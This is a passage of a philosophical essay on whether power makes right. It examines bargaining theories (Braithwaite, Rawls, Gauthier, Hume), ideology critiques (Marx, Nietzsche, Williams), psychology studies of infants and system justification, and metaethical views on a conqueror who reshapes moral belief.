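Matthew gets nine more evenings because he minds the noise less. If the talks break down and both men play every night, Luke will be miserable and Matthew only annoyed. Matthew has this advantage without being stronger than Luke or threatening him with violence. Luke could improve his share by learning to enjoy the noise, or by convincing Matthew that he enjoys it.

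The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) objected to this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He changed the example so that Matthew plays the drums and does not care whether Luke, now a violinist, plays. By Braithwaite's reasoning, it would be fair for Matthew to drum whenever he liked. Rawls thought this was clearly wrong, and that Braithwaite had started from the two men's actual preferences and circumstances without asking whether these were a morally acceptable place to start. In Rawls's view, "to each according to his threat advantage" was not a conception of justice, because people adopt principles of justice to avoid settling their disputes by force and cunning.

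Braithwaite could reply that an arbitrator should not take sides between people's tastes, and that ignoring how much Luke hates the noise would be arbitrary too. But an arbitrator could take Luke's dislike of noise as a reason to protect him from it, while Braithwaite's method treats it as a weakness for Matthew to exploit.

Rawls proposed that people should choose principles of justice as if they did not know their own strength, talents or tastes. Someone who does not know whether he is Luke or Matthew cannot use Matthew's advantage. This removes threats from the bargain, but a person who knows he is strong may ask why he should care what he would have agreed to without knowing it. Rawls relied on people's sense of justice to make them care.

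### Gauthier's masters and slaves

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier (1932–2023) wanted an answer that would persuade people without a sense of justice. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he tried to show that rational people who care only about their own interests would accept moral limits on what they do, because everyone gains when everyone accepts them. But the bargain had to exclude whatever the parties had gained by coercing each other beforehand.

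His rule is that nobody may improve his own position by making another person worse off than she would have been without him. Without the band, the villagers would still have their water, so the band may not count the 60 buckets it gained by seizing the well. If the fair starting point is the fallbacks before the raid, each side starts with 20 buckets and should get 50.

Gauthier supports the rule with a story about masters and slaves. The masters spend a great deal on guards and whips. One master suggests freeing the slaves if they agree to keep serving voluntarily. The masters would save the cost of coercion, and the slaves would escape the beatings. The two sides agree, and the masters put away the whips. The former slaves then ask why they should keep serving now that nobody can force them to, and the agreement collapses.

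Suppose that under slavery the masters had 60 and the slaves nothing, and that the agreement gives the masters 80 and the former slaves 20. Once the coercion ends, the former slaves could do as well as the masters without an agreement, so they will hold out for 50. Gauthier concludes that it is not rational to keep an agreement that merely reflects coercion after the coercion has ended. Masters who want a lasting agreement should start from what each side could have without force.

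The story shows that a master would be foolish to throw away his whip. A prudent one would keep a few guards. If they reduced his gains by 5, he would still have 75, more than the 50 he would get by bargaining with free people. Gauthier's argument works when peace removes the advantage that produced the bargain, but many advantages last. For example, the owners of the only well in a valley can keep it for centuries.

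Gauthier adds that someone known to accept any terms invites exploitation, so it is rational to be the sort of person who accepts only fair ones. A union known for striking over bad offers may get better ones. But this reputation helps only if the other side would rather improve its offer than wait. Slaves who refuse the 20 may starve before the unharvested crops affect the masters.

Gauthier thought that rights came from the rule against counting the gains of coercion, and that the rule did not already assume them. To apply it, we only have to compare a person's position with what it would have been if someone else had been absent. We can often do that without knowing who has a right to what. For example, the villagers would have had more water if the band had been absent, whoever owned the well.

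The American economist James Buchanan, in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), instead began with the distribution that people would reach by producing, stealing and defending their goods without any rules. He accepted that if some people were much stronger than others, the bargain might resemble a contract of slavery. A strong man will prefer this starting point, and he can argue that his strength is as much his own as a farmer's skill is the farmer's. Gauthier replies that the farmer's skill does not leave others worse off than they would be without him, whereas the strong man's robberies do. This difference is important, but only to someone who already thinks it is wrong to gain by making others worse off.

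So Gauthier has to defend his rule as either prudent or fair. An appeal to prudence will not persuade people whose power is likely to last. If he appeals to fairness instead, he assumes something very close to a claim-right against robbery, and the bargain settles only what people should do with the gains from cooperation once that right is in place.

The rule is also hard to apply to Luke and Matthew. Each could play on all 43 evenings if the other were absent. They cannot both do so, which means that living next door to each other leaves them a loss to divide and no gain. Sharing the loss equally would give each of them 21 and a half evenings. That seems fairer than Braithwaite's answer, but the rule against worsening each other's position does not imply that they should share the loss equally.

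### Creatures who cannot fight back

Hume saw that this kind of theory gives no rights to those who have nothing to bargain with. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined a species of rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never make us "feel the effects of their resentment". He thought the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice. They could have no rights or property against us, and would have to give up anything we wanted.

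In terms of the earlier bargain, the strong side could take all 100 units by itself, so its fallback would be 100. The creatures' fallback would be zero. Because their cooperation would add nothing, there would be no gain to divide, and they would get nothing.

Hume thought justice was a set of conventions, such as respect for property, that people follow because everyone benefits from them. On this view, strength alone does not create rights, but equality of power matters because it gives each person a reason to follow the conventions. Hume imagined rational creatures too weak to resist humans. They would fall outside these conventions because humans would gain nothing by including them.

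Hume also said that their great superiority over the Indians had "tempted" Europeans to think of them as creatures too weak to resist, and to throw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. "Tempted" suggests that the Europeans were wrong. But if their only mistake was to overestimate their advantage, they would not have been mistaken if they had had better guns. The miners in California probably did not overestimate their advantage. Hume also observed that men in every country have enough force, when united, to keep women in slavery, but that women usually manage to break up the alliance by their charm. On this account, the property of a woman whom men did not find charming would be insecure.

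Defenders of bargaining theories reply that the strong often care about the weak and will bargain on their behalf, as parents do for a baby. But this protects only those who have powerful friends. Defenders also reply that anyone may become old, ill or disabled, so even a selfish person has a reason to support rules that protect people in that condition. This argument supports health insurance, but it does not help people who have been severely disabled from birth, since the bargainers know they will never be in that position. It helps Hume's creatures even less, because no human can become one.

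The American philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf has a more ingenious reply. He argues that people who depend on each other's help could make a practice of refusing it to anyone who neglects the vulnerable. Each would then have a selfish reason to look after people who can never repay or punish him. If a farmer let a helpless neighbour starve, for example, the other farmers would refuse to help with his harvest. So a bargain among the strong can protect the weak. But the same farmers could instead help only each other, and their interests need not lead them to prefer the kinder practice.

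Gauthier mostly accepted the conclusion. He wrote that animals, the unborn and people disabled from birth fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. A defender can add that mutual benefit is the basis of only one part of morality, and that sympathy or humanity covers the rest, as Hume thought. This division is reasonable if the duties of humanity are strong enough. Hume's "gentle usage" would forbid us to torture the creatures, and perhaps to let them starve.

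But humanity, as Hume describes it here, gives the creatures no claim-right. Someone who robs one of them behaves badly without wronging it, and the creature has no more standing to complain than an onlooker. Hume says these creatures are rational and can feel resentment, so they presumably think they do have a complaint.

Suppose that one spring the weaker creatures discover a berry that is harmless to them and poisonous to us. By summer we are afraid to steal from them, so we agree to respect their burrows and stores of food. On Hume's account, they now have property. Yet they could not demand the return of what we took in the winter, because it was not theirs when we took it.

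## Judging power when power shapes moral belief

On Hume's account, the weak creatures gained property when we began to fear them. But anyone could still ask whether the winter's thefts were wrong at the time, and the discovery of a poisonous berry in spring has no bearing on the answer. The main objection to "might makes right" is that although power determines what happens, we can still judge what happens morally, and the fact that someone managed to do a thing does not settle whether he should have done it.

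Outcomes can still matter when we judge a conquest. A utilitarian, who judges actions by the happiness they produce, will want to know how many people it killed and how the survivors lived. But the conqueror's victory did not make happiness the right standard, and he may be judged badly by it. His power shapes many of the facts a judge has to consider, though it does not determine which of them count in his favour.

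An action can be judged wrong before anyone carries it out. If a general plans to burn a village, an aide can tell him at once that it would be wrong, because the villagers have done nothing to deserve it. That reason will be just as good if rain cancels the attack. When people talk of judging the powerful "after the fact", the judgment comes after only in the logical sense that a verdict has to be about some action, which may be one that somebody has only planned. The general needs reasons like the aide's too, just as Leibniz's powerful judge did, because he has the power either to burn the village or to spare it.

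### Who makes the judges

But powerful people ran many of the schools and churches where the aide, and everyone who will later judge the general, learned their morals. If power shapes the judges' morals, perhaps it also determines their verdict.

Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels gave the best-known version of this challenge in *The German Ideology* (written 1845–46). They held that in every age the ruling ideas are those of the ruling class. The class that owns the land and factories also controls the means of spreading ideas, so people without such means mostly take in what others produce. Each new ruling class also has to present its own interest as everyone's interest. Thrasymachus had already said that rulers use talk of justice to control their subjects, but Marx and Engels's account does not require rulers to lie. They thought a ruling class has its own thinkers, who make a living by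 developing its illusions about itself and may sincerely share them.

Sometimes the control was deliberate. In 1807 a London publisher printed a Bible for enslaved people in the British West Indies. Its editors left out most of the Old Testament, including the Israelites' escape from Egypt, and kept St Paul's instruction to servants to obey their masters.

Friedrich Nietzsche blamed the weak for reshaping morality in their own favor. In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), he wrote that ancient nobles called themselves "good", meaning strong and well-born, and called common people "bad", meaning low, without much hating them. The weak hated the nobles but could not fight them, so, led by priests, they took revenge by changing the values. They called the strong "evil" and gave the name "good" to the patience and meekness that they could not avoid. Nietzsche compared them to lambs who decide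 that birds of prey are evil and that whatever is least like a bird of prey must be good.

This resembles Callicles' complaint about the laws of the weak, but Nietzsche was more ambivalent. He thought the priests had made human beings sick but had also made them interesting for the first time.

Marx and Nietzsche can each explain why a poor man believes that meekness is a virtue. For Marx, the belief is useful to his landlord, while for Nietzsche it lets him feel superior to his landlord. Both could be right if the weak invented the belief and the strong later found a use for it. In that case, moral ideas don't simply follow power, because people can come to rule while holding ideas that condemn them.

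A ruling idea has to be fairly general to persuade people of every rank, and a general idea also applies to the rulers. In December 1511, on the island of Hispaniola, the Dominican friar Antonio de Montesinos preached to the Spanish colonists of Santo Domingo that they were living in mortal sin, and asked them by what right they kept the native Taíno in slavery. He judged them by their own religion, which their empire was spreading. Marx and Engels can explain why everyone in the church was a Christian, but the colonists still had to answer the friar's question.

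### When the origin of a belief is a reason for doubt

A belief can come from a disreputable source and still be true. If a bribed teacher tells a child that seven times eight is fifty-six, the answer is still correct. Nietzsche recognized this in a section he added to *The Gay Science* in 1887, where he said that even if a morality had grown out of an error, discovering this would not even touch the question of its value.

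A belief's origin gives reason for doubt when it would have produced the same belief whether or not the belief was true. If six harvests in ten are good and a state newspaper announces a good harvest every year, a reader who knows this should be 60 percent confident of a good harvest both before and after opening the paper. If the paper instead announced a good harvest after 90 percent of good harvests and 20 percent of bad ones, the same headline should raise the reader's confidence to about 87 percent.

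The band at the well could run a school the way the first newspaper was run. Whether the band had bought the well or stolen it, the teachers would say that the band owns it and punish any child who doubted this. A thousand graduates who agreed would then be no better evidence than one. They might still be right, but to find out, someone would have to look at how the band got the well.

Nietzsche's suspicion applies to the villagers too. Their children learned about the raid from bitter grandparents, who might have called the band thieves even if it had won the well fairly. But setting aside both upbringings still leaves a basis for judging the raid, because the band drove people at spearpoint from water they had always used. Villagers can give that as a reason to a stranger with no stake in the quarrel.

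A more sweeping sceptic might say that we should trust no moral belief, because power and resentment together explain them all. A conqueror can't use this argument to justify his rule, because it would discredit both the belief that he is entitled to rule and the belief that he is not.

### Williams's demand

The English philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) built this worry about manufactured belief into an account of political legitimacy. In the essays published as *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), he agreed with Hobbes that the first task of politics is to secure order, safety and the conditions for people to trust and cooperate with one another. But a state that does this by terrorising some of its people has become part of the problem it was supposed to solve. Williams therefore held that a state must offer a justification of its power to each person over whom it claims authority,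 a requirement he called the basic legitimation demand.

Williams's example of people who receive no such justification is the helots, whom the Spartans forced to farm their land. Sparta's magistrates formally declared war on them every year. Williams thought that the Spartans could give the helots no reason not to revolt, and that the helots were enemies living inside the country.

A ruler could try to meet the demand by pointing out that his subjects accept his rule. Williams replied with what he called the critical theory principle, that acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power that needs justifying produced the acceptance. The ruler offers his subjects' acceptance as something in addition to his power, but if his power produced it, it gives his rule no separate support. Rousseau had made a similar complaint about the word "right".

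The principle is hard to apply because nearly every government pays for schools, and nearly every school teaches children to think fairly well of their country. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams suggested asking whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. A woman who learned that the state paid her arithmetic teacher would still trust her multiplication tables, but an enslaved man in Jamaica who learned that a story of escape from slavery had been removed from his Bible would have good reason to reconsider what it seemed to teach him.

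A very thorough education could defeat the test, because its graduates might learn exactly how their teachers had shaped them and still be grateful. One could discount their gratitude because the same teachers produced it, but then nothing the graduates said could count in the regime's favour, even if it governed them well. It seems better to treat Williams's principle as a rule about evidence. If a ruler's power has produced people's acceptance of his rule, he needs some other justification for it, and he may have one.

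Williams did not expect the same justification to work everywhere. He thought a king's appeal to God might once have made sense to his subjects as a reason to obey, but would not satisfy most people now.

### Toddlers, bullies and bosses

Psychologists can study how much power affects people's opinions of the powerful. Some have studied toddlers, who have had little time to absorb an ideology.

*Toddlers prefer those who win but not when they win by force* (2018), by Ashley Thomas, Barbara Sarnecka and colleagues, reports experiments in which children aged 21 to 31 months watched two puppets try to cross a stage and block each other's path. In one version, a puppet eventually gave way, and 20 of the 23 toddlers then reached for the puppet that had got across. Random reaching would favour the winner that strongly only about once in 4,000 tries. Another group of 22 toddlers saw one puppet win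 by knocking the other down, and 18 of them reached for the loser. Five further experiments ruled out other explanations.

Toddlers seem to like a winner only if the loser gives way. Bonobos prefer dominant individuals "no matter how they achieve their dominance", according to the psychologist Kiley Hamlin, quoted in MPR News' *Toddlers like winners, but how they win matters* (2018). In a follow-up with human infants aged 10 to 16 months, however, 24 of 30 chose the puppet that gave way, Medical Xpress' *Infants 10 to 16 months old prefer those who yield in conflicts* (2019) reports. Sarnecka's explanation, in Ashbach's *Babies prefer those who defer in conflicts, toddlers pick winners* (2019), is that toddlers may have begun to notice that high-status humans can be useful to people below them.

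Margoni, Baillargeon and Surian (2018), in *Infants distinguish between leaders and bullies*, studied what infants expect rather than whom they like. They showed cartoons to 96 infants aged 21 months, 16 in each of six conditions. Three characters were playing ball when a fourth arrived. In the leader version, the three bowed to her and gave her their ball. In the bully version, she hit each of them with a stick and took it. Later she came back, told them that it was time for bed, and watched them go into a house. They then either stayed inside and closed their eyes or went back out to the field. Infants tend to look longer at events they did not expect, so the researchers timed how long they looked at each ending:

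| Who gave the order | Average seconds looking when the others obeyed | Average seconds looking when they disobeyed |
|---|---|---|
| A leader, who then left | 34.1 | 43.5 |
| A bully, who then left | 45.1 | 41.4 |
| A bully, who stayed | 35.1 | 44.0 |
| A friendly character with no power, who then left | 42.5 | 35.7 |

The infants apparently expected the others to keep obeying the leader after she left, but to obey the bully reliably only while she was there. The small difference found in the bully's absence could easily be chance. The carter treats the baron much like the bully when she pays the toll only on nights his soldiers are at the bridge. In the first experiment the leader wore a bigger headdress than the bully, but the pattern was the same in the two remaining conditions, where neither wore one.

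The leader stood out because the others bowed to her. She had done nothing to deserve it, and a tyrant whose subjects had learned to bow would presumably have passed for a leader too. In his own summary of the study, Margoni calls the findings a first step and says other researchers still need to replicate them.

A famous 2007 study by Hamlin and colleagues found that younger babies preferred a character who helped another up a hill to one who pushed it down, but a much larger recent test, which Hamlin joined, did not reproduce the result. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 567 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in 37 laboratories. Some of them saw characters push a lifeless object instead. Of those who saw the helper and the hinderer, 49 percent chose the helper, about what chance would produce. This doesn't refute the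 puppet experiments, which used older children and a different scene, but it is a reason to be cautious about results from groups of about twenty.

Research on adults comes closer to Marx's concern. System justification theory, which the psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994, holds that people want to see their society as fair, even when it treats them badly. *A sense of powerlessness fosters system justification* (van der Toorn, Feinberg and colleagues, 2015) reports five studies of this tendency among people who felt powerless. In a nationally representative sample of American employees, those who depended more on their job for money tended to see their supervisor's authority as more legitimate. In a second study, people with a general sense of powerlessness tended to think better of the economic system.

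Neither finding shows the direction of influence, so the other three studies were experiments. Krakovsky (2015) describes one in which some participants wrote about a time they had felt powerless, while the researchers led others to feel powerful. Everyone then read about inequalities, such as the gender pay gap, and chose between an explanation that blamed the system and one that excused it. Participants who had written about feeling powerless were more likely to choose the one that excused it. Robb Willer, one of the researchers, suggests that this may be why dictators try to make citizens feel powerless.

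Later results are less favourable to the theory. In *A sense of power and system justification*, Morinaga, Higashi and colleagues (2019) found almost no correlation between 91 Japanese students' overall sense of power and how fair they thought society was. When feelings of power and powerlessness were scored separately, students who scored high on either tended to approve of society a little more. In a second study, 53 students recalled either using power over someone or being under someone else's power. The two groups' average approval of society was nearly the same, at 3.42 and 3.47 on a six-point scale. These samples were too small to rule out a modest effect. But FORRT's *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*, an entry in an online record of replications, also lists a 2026 paper from Japan whose two experiments found none of the effects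 predicted by a related 2005 study.

The large surveys mostly measure status rather than a feeling of powerlessness, and their results point the other way. Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues, including van der Toorn, surveyed 12,788 people in 30 countries for *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries* (2020). Those who placed themselves higher in society thought the system more legitimate, and none of the eight factors the researchers examined reversed this. Buchel, Luijkx and Achterberg, in *Objective and Subjective Socioeconomic Status as Sources of Status-Legitimacy Effect* (2021), likewise found that better-off people accepted more inequality on average among 46,448 respondents from 28 countries. They did find signs that inequality made objectively disadvantaged people more inclined to defend the system, but found no such signs among people who only saw themselves as low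 in status.

In Valdes's thesis *Across borders and time* (2025), data from 42 countries mostly fit the simpler idea that people defend systems that benefit them or their group. The exception came after New Zealand's 2023 election, when disadvantaged voters on the losing side continued to support the system. A feeling that the system was under threat explained their support better than optimism about the future did.

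ISSEP's *Précis for A Theory of System Justification* argues from history that even slavery and apartheid long enjoyed "perceived legitimacy". But the people they oppressed may not have seen them as legitimate. The political scientist James Scott, in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), collected evidence that slaves, serfs and untouchables often deferred to their masters in public and mocked them in private. Hume's usurper would also have looked legitimate to a visitor, even though his subjects quietly hated him for ten years.

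None of these results could show who is in the right, because they describe what people approve of, and facts alone do not establish what people ought to do. Knocking people down would still be wrong if all 22 toddlers had reached for the puppet that did the pushing, and some bosses would still be cheating on wages even if every employee who needed his job thought his boss was fair.

The results can help us decide whose approval of a system is good evidence that it is just. If powerlessness makes people approve of a system, the approval of powerless people is weak evidence. If the large surveys are right and mainly comfortable people approve, their approval is suspect too, because they gain from the system. In either case, how much a ruler's high ratings count in his favor depends on why people approve of him.

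### A conqueror who leaves no dissenters

Williams's principle assumes that someone is left to apply it. A conqueror might win every war, burn the old books and have teachers raise three generations to believe that her conquest was just, until nobody alive thinks otherwise. Whether that shared belief would make the conquest just depends partly on what moral judgements are, which is a question in metaethics.

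A moral realist holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, the conquest was wrong and everyone is now mistaken about it, just as they would be if she had taught them that the sun goes round the earth.

But people could rediscover the truth about the earth, because the planets would keep appearing where the false theory said they shouldn't. It is less obvious what evidence would correct a false belief about justice. A realist can answer that the grounds for judging the conquest unjust have survived. The conqueror's subjects still know what it is like to lose a child, and one of them might notice that the official argument for the conquest would equally justify someone else in conquering *them*. This is a fair answer, but it assumes that people's feelings and reasoning are reliable, and these too were shaped by their history. The American philosopher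 Sharon Street argued in 2006 that since evolution shaped our values to help our ancestors reproduce, it would be a remarkable coincidence if they matched moral truths that exist independently of us. A realist who distrusts the conqueror's schooling needs to explain why the influences on the realist's own moral beliefs were more reliable.

Relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to some set of standards, such as those of a society. In a simple version, the conquest was wrong by the standards of the people the conqueror defeated and is right by those of their great-grandchildren, and there is no further question about which standards are correct. Power comes closer to making right on this view than on any other that takes morality seriously. Even so, if she had held the world by force without changing anyone's mind, she would have remained in the wrong by her subjects'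 standards. Her new standards would also bind her, so if her schools taught that nobody may break an oath, she would do wrong by breaking one.

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman, who defended relativism in 1975, thought that a morality rests on an implicit agreement among people of unequal power. He used this to explain why most of us think it is worse to harm someone than to refuse to help. Everyone gains from a rule against harm, while a strict duty to help would mostly burden the rich and strong. If Harman was right, unequal bargaining has already shaped ordinary morality. But recognizing this may be a reason to revise the agreement, for instance by asking more of the rich.

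Near the end, one old woman still remembers the invasion and says that it was unjust. On the simple version of relativism, her claim is false because it conflicts with her society's standards, and it became false as the people who agreed with her died. A relativist can avoid this ugly consequence by judging the conquest by the standards of whoever is speaking. Then we and the old woman both speak truly when we call the conquest wrong, but so do the great-grandchildren when they call it right.

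Expressivists think that to call the conquest wrong is to express an attitude, such as disapproval, or a commitment about how to live, rather than to describe a fact. The English philosopher Simon Blackburn, a leading expressivist, denies that the conquest would therefore stop being wrong if everybody approved of it. He argues that kicking a dog is wrong because of the dog's pain, not because we disapprove of it. Someone who says "If we all came to approve of it, it would be fine" is expressing a moral attitude of her own, and a bad one. So an expressivist can condemn the conquest in an imagined world where everyone approves of it, even one where the conqueror's teachers have taught him to approve of it too.

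The expressivist's difficulty is that the conqueror's graduates can do the same in reverse. They approve of the conquest and would approve of it even in a world where everyone condemned it. The expressivist will say they are mistaken, but on his theory this only expresses his attitude again, and no independent fact shows his attitude is better than theirs. Many people find that unsatisfying, but it doesn't help the conqueror much, since no such fact supports her either.

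### Whether a verdict without force is idle

The conqueror might not care about the moral realist's verdict. Stalin is said to have asked how many divisions the Pope had, and she could similarly ask what use the verdict is if nobody can enforce it against her.

"Idle" could mean that the verdict is empty or that it has no effects. It isn't empty, because a verdict can be true even if nobody can act on it, just as a doctor can correctly diagnose a disease that nobody knows how to cure.

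A verdict can influence anyone who still has a choice to make, even if it never influences the ruler. The general needs soldiers to burn the village, and each of them has to decide whether to light his torch. After Montesinos preached in Santo Domingo, the leading colonists demanded that he retract his sermon, but he repeated it the following Sunday. Most of them kept their slaves, and within a few decades the Taíno of Hispaniola had almost died out. But Bartolomé de las Casas, a priest who had held Taíno labourers himself, gave them up in 1514 and spent most of the next fifty years arguing against the conquest. The sermon is famous because Las Casas wrote it down. Montesinos's verdict would have been just as correct if Las Casas had never heard of it, but it would have had less effect.

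People can also reach a verdict before they have the power to enforce it. A family that lists what the soldiers took from its house will probably get nothing back this year. If the soldiers ever leave, the list will show what to ask for, and the claim will hold even if the family was too weak to press it earlier. The conqueror evidently burned the books because she understood that records could support such claims.
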